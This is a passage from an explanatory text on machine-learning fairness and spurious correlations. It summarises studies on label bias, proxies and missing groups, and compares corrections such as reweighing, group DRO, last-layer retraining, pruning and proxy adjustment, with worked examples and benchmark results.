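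Those 16 results justify investigation but do not establish discrimination, because the data describe areas instead of individual customers, the loss records are older than the prices, and the regressions leave out permitted factors that the insurers may have used. The test would also miss an insurer that set its prices entirely by a proxy W, because W would already explain every price and adding A would change nothing. Comparing prices directly helps to detect such cases. At all 34 insurers, the quote was $34 to $158 a year higher in mostly minority areas than in white areas with similar recorded risk.

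### Missing groups and wrong labels

These tests can find several faults in one dataset, so a builder needs to know which do the most damage. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Marina Ceccon and colleagues (2025) deliberately introduced faults into five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets and measured the effect.

In one experiment, they removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept the whole group and changed 20%, 80% or all of its positive labels to negative. They left the test data alone and repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average equal opportunity gap for logistic regression on the records and neural networks on the images. One dataset appears twice because they tested two of its attributes.

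| Dataset and attribute | Original gap | Group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), sex | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (by community), race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
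| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German credit, age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, sex | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin disease), skin colour | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Removing the disadvantaged group usually made little difference. The gap grew significantly only for sex in Adult and in the X-rays, and it shrank for marital status. Flipping labels did far more harm. In Adult, flipping a fifth of women's positive labels widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. The effects of removal varied more with other models. With random forests, removing women from Adult raised the gap from 0.10 to 0.30, while removing the disadvantaged group from Crime lowered it from 0.33 to 0.16.

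Wrong labels did the most damage where proxies were strong. In Adult, flipping all the positive labels cut the share of high-earning women the model recognised from 53% to 5%, while the share for men barely moved, from 61% to 60%. The model could infer sex from the other features, so it could learn the false pattern for women alone. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with sex, one at a time, flipping labels had less effect on the gap between women and men.

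The COMPAS results show that the gap between groups can be misleading on its own. The dataset's proxies are weak, so the model could not confine the damage to one group. Among people with no recorded reoffence, the share it classified correctly fell from 68% to 7% for Black defendants and from 85% to 22% for white defendants, yet the gap only narrowed from 17 to 15 percentage points. Another type of model ended up classifying none of these people correctly in either group, so its gap was zero.

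The German credit results also show the problem with small groups. The dataset has only 1,000 applicants, and each test set held a tenth of them, so a typical test included about 11 young applicants with good credit. A different decision for one of them would change their rate by nine percentage points. The original gap of 0.07 had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the ten repetitions, so it is almost no evidence of whether the model was fair to young people.

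The test data may also be biased. Ceccon and colleagues call them "unbiased", but explain in a footnote that they mean only random samples of the original data without added faults. In COMPAS, the original labels come from arrests. If police arrest Black reoffenders more often than white ones, the test labels contain the same error as the training labels, and the original gap of 0.17 does not measure a gap in correctly identifying people who did not reoffend.

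The objection weakens the finding about missing groups more than the finding about flipped labels. The large effects of flipping labels are changes from a common starting point, and existing errors in the test labels are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.01 to 0.48. But if a group's labels are already wrong, a model trained on them learns those errors and scores better on a test that contains the same errors. A test with correct labels might show that removing the group helps or harms the model.

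The sizes of the two faults are also hard to compare. Nobody expects every positive label in a group to be wrong, although the results at 20% are concerning. The flips were random, whereas real errors tend to follow a pattern, such as missing mild illness more often than severe illness. A missing group matters less when the same features predict the label in everyone. Face analysis may be different, because a model trained mostly on lighter faces has little chance to learn what darker ones look like.

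Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to justify leaving people out. They recommend that builders with little good data about a disadvantaged group prioritize using it for testing over training, because they can't check how a model treats a group without examples from that group.

### The Data Bias Profile

Builders can't flip labels to find out how many were already wrong, so Ceccon and colleagues propose a Data Bias Profile, a set of three measures that need no outside data.

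**Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the dataset minus the disadvantaged group's share. In the Adult dataset, 68% of the people are men and 32% are women, so the difference is 0.36. Whether that is a problem depends on the population in which someone will use the model.

**Separation difference** is meant to detect label bias. The builder trains an ordinary model and calculates four probabilities, each for a random pair of people. The numbers here are invented and describe a loan model in which group A is advantaged.

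| The model ranks | above | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a good borrower in A | a bad borrower in B | 0.90 |
| a good borrower in B | a bad borrower in A | 0.70 |
| a good borrower in A | a bad borrower in A | 0.85 |
| a good borrower in B | a bad borrower in B | 0.79 |

The separation difference is the average of the two gaps:

((0.90 − 0.70) + (0.85 − 0.79)) / 2 = 0.13

If the records wrongly list some good borrowers in group B as bad, good and bad borrowers in B become harder to tell apart, which lowers the last figure. A model that can recognise members of B will also learn to score them too low, which lowers the second figure.

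**Proxy strength** is the AUC for predicting the protected attribute from the other features, as described earlier.

When Ceccon and colleagues added one fault at a time, the measure matched to that fault generally rose and the other two stayed roughly constant. The exception was COMPAS, where flipping labels barely changed the separation difference. This is a serious limitation, because the flipped labels greatly harmed both groups in that dataset.

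A high separation difference can also occur in accurate data. Good and bad borrowers in group B may be harder to tell apart using the features the bank collects. Ceccon and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to distinguish faulty data from accurate data about groups that really differ, and they set no threshold for any of the measures. The profile is more useful for comparing datasets or deciding which label to check against an independent measurement.

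It may also help a builder predict whether a correction will work. For marital status in Adult, where the profile showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, dropping the feature most correlated with marital status greatly reduced the demographic parity and equal opportunity gaps. In Folktables, where the proxies were weak, dropping the corresponding feature had almost no effect.

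## Correcting the data or the training, and checking the result

A builder who has found an unwanted correlation can change the data, change the training or abandon the model. The right choice depends on where the correlation came from.

| Source of the correlation | Remedy to try first | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The selection left out certain cases | Collect the missing cases | Nobody can reach them |
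| The label records something other than what the decision needs | Relabel, or predict a different outcome | No better measurement exists |
| The labels are sound, but some combinations are rare | Rebalance the data, or change the training objective | Too few examples of the rare combination |
| A feature reveals a protected attribute | Drop or adjust the feature | Other features reveal the same thing |

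The wrong remedy can leave a bias in place. If a hospital uses cost as its label for medical need, giving Black patients' records more weight will not help much, because the model will still predict costs. Relabelling is expensive, but a developer can start by relabelling a random sample from each group to see whether the original labels are less accurate for one of them.

Declining to build the system makes sense when nobody could tell whether a correction had worked. A builder who has only arrest records can equalise the predicted risk in two districts, but can't find out whether the new scores reflect actual offending more accurately.

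### Reweighing

Reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, leaves every record as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. Each combination of group and label gets the weight

P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is the share of the data this combination would have if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. Suppose an employer has records of 50 women and 50 men, and the label is positive for 10 of the women and 30 of the men.

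| Combination | People | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, positive | 10 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 20 |
| Women, negative | 40 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, positive | 30 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 20 |
| Men, negative | 20 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 | 30 |

Both groups now have a positive rate of 40%, so sex alone no longer predicts the label. During training, the program multiplies each example's error by its weight before adding it to the total.

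The method takes little computation and works with almost any learning algorithm, but it changes only the overall rates. If managers wrongly gave good women negative labels, those labels stay wrong. The ten women they rated positively count double, but this adds no new information. Sex may still predict the label within one department. If the difference in rates was real, the model will now tend to overestimate women and underestimate men.

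### The Waterbirds benchmark

Researchers often compare corrections on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water scenes. The background predicts the type of bird in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. Researchers judge a method by its worst-group accuracy, and the worst group is usually the waterbirds on land, which have only 56 training pictures. If bird and background were independent, 825 of the 4,795 training pictures would show a waterbird on land, so reweighing would give each of the 56 a weight of about 15.

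Since the pictures are artificial, researchers can vary the strength of the correlation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained ordinary networks on three versions of the dataset. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the background matched the bird in half the pictures, 73.8% when it matched in 95% of them and 38.4% when it matched in all of them. Ordinary training on balanced pictures, where they can be collected, therefore works about as well as the best corrections do with unbalanced ones.

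### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where loss is a measure of the error on an example. A network can get all 56 waterbirds on land wrong with little effect on that average. Sagawa and colleagues instead choose the model with the smallest value of

max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, keeps a weight for each group and repeats four steps:

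1. Pick a group and draw an example from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast the weights change.
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.0. With η = 1, one update gives 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61 and 0.5 × e^1.0 = 1.36. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives weights of 0.31 and 0.69, so the group with the higher loss now has more than twice the weight of the other.

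At first this made little difference on two of the three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues tried. A large network can classify nearly every training example correctly, partly by memorising the exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in every group, so the method has nothing to rebalance, even though the network still fails on new exceptions.

The solution was to stop the network from fitting the training data perfectly, either by ending training early or by penalising large weights much more than usual. With a strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6% for group DRO and 21.3% for ordinary training. A network limited in this way gets some training examples wrong, and with ordinary training those errors fall mostly on the smallest groups. This is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli's theorem about penalties in linear regression.

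Networks memorise small groups more easily than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the builder tunes. This term is about eight times larger for the 56 waterbirds on land than for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

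They also compared group DRO with upweighting, which samples every group equally often. After searching more widely for good settings, they got the following worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

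Upweighting did worse than ordinary training on MultiNLI. Its weights depend only on group size, so they stay the same even when the network has learned one group and is failing on another. Group DRO adjusts its weights during training, but it requires a group label for every training example. Its average accuracy was also 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than with ordinary training.

### Retraining only the last layer

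A network's last layer sets the weight of each feature that the earlier layers extract from a picture. Kirichenko and colleagues suspected that this layer was mostly at fault. When they tested their ordinary networks on birds against a plain grey background, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Even the network trained without exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background got 94% on grey backgrounds. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

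The correction is simple:

1. Train a network in the usual way.
2. Take a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group, preferably ones the network has not trained on, and run them through the network to get their features.
3. Keep the earlier layers fixed and fit a new last layer to those features by logistic regression.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists last-layer retraining at 92.9% worst-group accuracy and 94.2% average accuracy on Waterbirds. Retraining takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for large image models. The builder needs group labels only for the small set used in retraining, but that set must contain enough exceptions to the unwanted correlation. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) describes this set as a dataset unaffected by the spurious features, which may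 be hard to find when the correlation holds almost everywhere.

A new last layer can't use a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues showed this with pictures that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The network had to identify the vehicle. Retraining the last layer worked poorly when the digit had predicted the vehicle perfectly in training, but it worked well when the digit had been right 99% of the time. The Waterbirds networks may also have benefited from earlier training on ImageNet's photographs, although similar results held on other datasets without such training.

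### Pruning or selecting examples when the groups are unknown

Often nobody has recorded the groups, or even knows what the unwanted cue is. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, looked for the training examples that cause a network to rely on a cue. In a collection of small photographs, they drew a line through 100 training pictures of one class, then tested whether the network assigned pictures of another class to that class when they had the line too. The network almost never made this mistake when the 100 marked pictures were the easiest to classify, but it misclassified nearly all the pictures with the line when the marked ones were the hardest, even though they were only 0.2% of the training set.

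Suppose a line appears in some of the training images of one kind of animal. If the animal is easy to recognise, the network can learn to ignore the line, but if the animal is blurred or unusual, the line may be the best clue available. Mulchandani and Kim therefore measure each example's error early in training and delete the hardest examples in each class. They tested this on a classifier for sex, where 10% of the men and none of the women in the training data wore glasses. Deleting the hardest examples made the classifier less likely to classify women with glasses as men.

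In NC State's *New Technique Overcomes Spurious Correlations Problem in AI*, Kim says the technique works even when people don't know which correlation their model uses. They still need to know roughly how strong it is. In Waterbirds, the background is such a strong cue that the hardest pictures are mostly those where it doesn't match the bird, and the network needs these pictures. Mulchandani and Kim therefore use group labels there and delete hard examples only from the groups where background and bird match. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.9%.

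Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, provide evidence that selecting training data by a simple difficulty score can go badly wrong. They ranked the pictures in Waterbirds by the same kind of early error and trained networks on a tenth of them. Worst-group accuracy was 39.9% with the easiest tenth, 62.2% with a random tenth and 88.1% with the hardest. On two other datasets, the hardest examples gave worse results than a random tenth. In *DROP*, Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) likewise found that existing pruning methods can produce highly biased classifiers.

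Fazla and Hashemi's own method separates the difficulty of the cue from the difficulty of the task. On Waterbirds it works like this:

1. Train a "background network". After each pass through the data, give more weight to the pictures it finds easiest, so that it relies on the background even more.
2. Train a "bird network" whose output is added to the log of the background network's probabilities. It gains little from learning what the background already predicts, so it has to learn about the birds.
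3. Score each picture by its average loss in each network. A high loss in the background network suggests an exception, and a high loss in the bird network suggests a bird that is hard to recognise.
4. Keep the likely exceptions, then fill the remaining places with other pictures, from easy birds to hard ones.

Training on all the pictures, with the two kinds of bird weighted equally, reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.2%. Ordinary training on only the selected tenth, about 480 pictures, reached 91.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

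Li and colleagues' method, CHORD, runs the same examples through several existing networks. Each network splits every class into typical examples and outliers, which look more like another class. CHORD then suppresses the differences between the two sets in the features of the model it is correcting. If an outlier moves back towards its own class, the suppressed difference was probably a misleading cue, so CHORD gives that outlier more weight when it retrains the last layer.

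### How the results compare

Here are the Waterbirds scores for each method. They come from different papers, and the row for ordinary training is from Li and colleagues.

| Method | Where it needs group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 72.6% | 97.3% |
| Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues) | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Last-layer retraining (Kirichenko and colleagues) | A small held-back set | 92.9% | 94.2% |
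| Pruning (Mulchandani and Kim) | Training and validation | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| Selecting a tenth (Fazla and Hashemi) | Nowhere | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| CHORD (Li and colleagues) | Nowhere | 93.1% | 95.5% |

CHORD has the highest score here, but the differences at the top are too small to rank the methods. The standard deviation is 0.4 points for CHORD when only the last layer is retrained, and 1.1 points for group DRO. The baselines differ more. Worst-group accuracy for ordinary training ranges from 60.0% in one of Sagawa and colleagues' experiments to 81.2% in Fazla and Hashemi's, so a builder should compare each method with the baseline in the same paper.

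"Nowhere" also makes CHORD sound less demanding than it is. CHORD corrects the model using the benchmark's validation images, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that validation sets in this field usually contain many examples from the rare groups. A builder whose validation data are as unbalanced as the training data may benefit less.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark, such as Waterbirds, can do poorly on another, as upweighting did on MultiNLI. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the problem at hand.

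### Adjusting a proxy without deleting it

When a feature reveals a protected attribute, companies often delete it and lose whatever else it predicted. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes adjusting it instead. The method starts with a test of proxy capacity, the extent to which a feature reveals who belongs to a group. It divides the feature's values into ranges and finds the one where the group's share is highest. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches

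T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

where π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B is how many times a range of values must multiply the odds of membership before the builder objects. A fixed limit would treat groups unequally. For example, a limit of 95% requires the odds to rise 19-fold for a group that makes up half the population, but about 614-fold for one that makes up 3%.

Looking for the highest share also catches proxies that an average would miss. If only members of one group have a rare value of a feature, that value reveals their membership completely, even though the feature reveals nothing about most people.

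To reduce a feature's proxy capacity, the method trains a second model, the adjuster, to calculate a correction for each person from their other features. Training minimises

(highest group share)² + λ × (average squared correction)

so a small λ allows larger corrections. The adjuster needs people's group membership only during training. Afterwards, the lender's model receives the adjusted feature and never the original.

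Sharma tested this on census data from California, using education to help predict whether people earned more than $50,000. People who gave their race as "some other race" were 11.7% of the total but 29.4% of those without a high-school diploma. The second figure is above the 28.4% threshold for B = 3, so education counted as a proxy. The table shows how much each version of the feature improved the model's AUC compared with deleting education.

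| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | Gain in AUC over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |

The stronger adjustment removed most of the concentration and kept 77% of the gain. Adding noise removed less of the concentration and lost almost all of the gain.

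These results describe one feature, not the decisions of a model that uses it. As Sharma acknowledges, several features that each pass the test can still reveal a person's group when combined. A flexible enough model could also learn the correction and subtract it to recover the original feature, because the correction depends only on the other features, which the lender's model has. A builder should therefore measure how well all the features together predict the group after the correction, and compare the model's errors across groups.

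Sharma also notes that it isn't settled whether companies may legally use group membership in this way when developing a model, and doesn't claim that an adjusted feature complies with discrimination law. Sharma works for Upstart, a US lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

### Corrections that do not last

Removing a correlation from the data does not always remove it from the model. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted collections of labelled texts to remove most of the association between individual words and labels. Models trained on the reweighted data were still biased towards those words. The study concludes that changing the distribution of existing training data may not be enough to reduce bias in language models.

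That conclusion may be too pessimistic. Balancing worked well for Waterbirds, which had one known cue and let the researchers create new pictures. Language has thousands of potential cues, and the study could balance only those on its list. It also used short texts, so longer ones might give different results. A builder who has reweighted a dataset still needs to test the model as well as the data.

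Deleting examples after training can also fail. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) took networks that had learned a cue from a few examples, deleted those examples and then trained the networks for the same length of time again. The networks still relied on the cue about as much as before. A second method, which estimates the effect of the deleted examples and subtracts it, did no better. Mulchandani and Kim had more success pruning the data before training, so a builder who finds bad examples after training should probably remove them and train a new model from scratch.

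Fairness corrections can fail when a model is used somewhere new. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) found that removing demographic shortcuts from medical imaging models narrowed the gaps between groups on familiar data without much loss of performance. The improvement did not carry over to data from elsewhere, possibly because the original cut-off scores do not suit the new hospital, as happened with the networks that moved from NIH to Stanford. The study suggests that monitoring a model where it is used may be more useful than a guarantee of fairness given at the start.

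Later work has clearly improved results on data like the training data, but it is less clear that it has solved this problem. On the chest X-rays in CheXpert, Li and colleagues used CHORD to raise worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 71.4% without group labels. Group DRO, which uses those labels, reached 74.5%. With CHORD, average accuracy fell from 89.8% to 81.6%. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so these results don't show how well the methods would work at another hospital.

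### Why removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy

Some loss of accuracy is expected when the remaining features are weak, or when removing a feature damages others, such as when blanking out a person also hides the sports equipment they are holding. Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang showed in 2020 that accuracy can fall even without these problems. A Stanford AI Lab post on their work gives a small example. Three genuine features determine the answer exactly, and a spurious feature s depends on the same three:

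y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃
s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and the other two at zero, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many rules fit it. Suppose training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as researchers believe neural networks tend to do. Without s, that rule is 2z₁. With s, it is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃.

The rule that uses s happens to be right about z₂, which never varied in training, and wrong about z₃. Removing s therefore increases the error for people who differ mainly in z₂ and reduces it for people who differ mainly in z₃. (The post's text reverses these two cases.) Khani and Liang prove that removing the spurious feature isn't guaranteed to help, even when it is independent of the label in the dataset.

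They found the same pattern in celebrity photographs. A network received a photograph and a note of whether the person wore earrings, and had to predict whether the person wore lipstick. Removing the note lowered overall accuracy by about one point, from 82%. Accuracy fell for people who wore both lipstick and earrings or neither, and rose for people who wore only one of them. Despite the small overall loss, the model had relied heavily on the note. When the researchers gave it false information about earrings, accuracy fell by about 17 points.

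The remedy again depends on the cause. If the genuine features are too weak, the builder needs better ones, such as sharper images. If the removal damaged other features, it needs to be more precise. If the training data contained too little variation, as in the example with z₂ and z₃, the builder needs more varied data, and Khani and Liang show that unlabelled examples can help. When a model has several spurious features, removing one can make it rely more on another, so the builder should retest for the others after each correction.

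### Judging whether a correction worked

The builder should set test data aside before making any correction, and leave it unweighted and unpruned. If someone reweights the test data to give women and men the same positive rate, it no longer represents the people the model will be used on. Deleting the hardest test examples may remove the exceptions the correction was meant to address. The builder also needs separate validation data for choosing between methods, because if someone tries 20 corrections and reports the best test score, that score will be partly due to luck.

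Untouched data can still have wrong labels, as arrest records do, so at least some test labels should come from a source that doesn't share the suspected error. Some test data should also come from a new site, chosen because the suspected cue works differently there.

The results should include the error for every group, not only the groups used in the correction. Li and colleagues tested models that recognise emotions in actors' voices. When they trained group DRO with groups based on race, its worst-group accuracy by race was 57.9%, compared with 61.5% for ordinary training. Its worst-group accuracy across combinations of sex and race was 48.4%, compared with 59.5%. They trained each model only once and didn't tune the settings, so group DRO could probably do better, but a builder who checked only the average accuracy of 74.0% would have missed the problem. Reporting each group's error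 also shows whether a gap narrowed because one group did better or because the other did worse.

Finally, the builder has to decide whether the improvement is worth the accuracy given up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a correction lowers accuracy on common cases from 98% to 94% and raises it on rare cases from 65% to 91%. If rare cases make up a share r of those the model will meet, overall accuracy improves when

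26r > 4(1 − r)

which means when r is above about 13%. If rare cases are only 5%, as in the Waterbirds training data, overall accuracy falls by 2.5 points. The correction may still be right if mistakes on the rare cases do more harm, or if the same people would otherwise bear most of the errors.

That judgement is easier to make honestly before seeing the results. The builder can write down the lowest acceptable accuracy for any group and the largest acceptable drop in overall accuracy, and commit to not releasing the model if no correction meets both limits.
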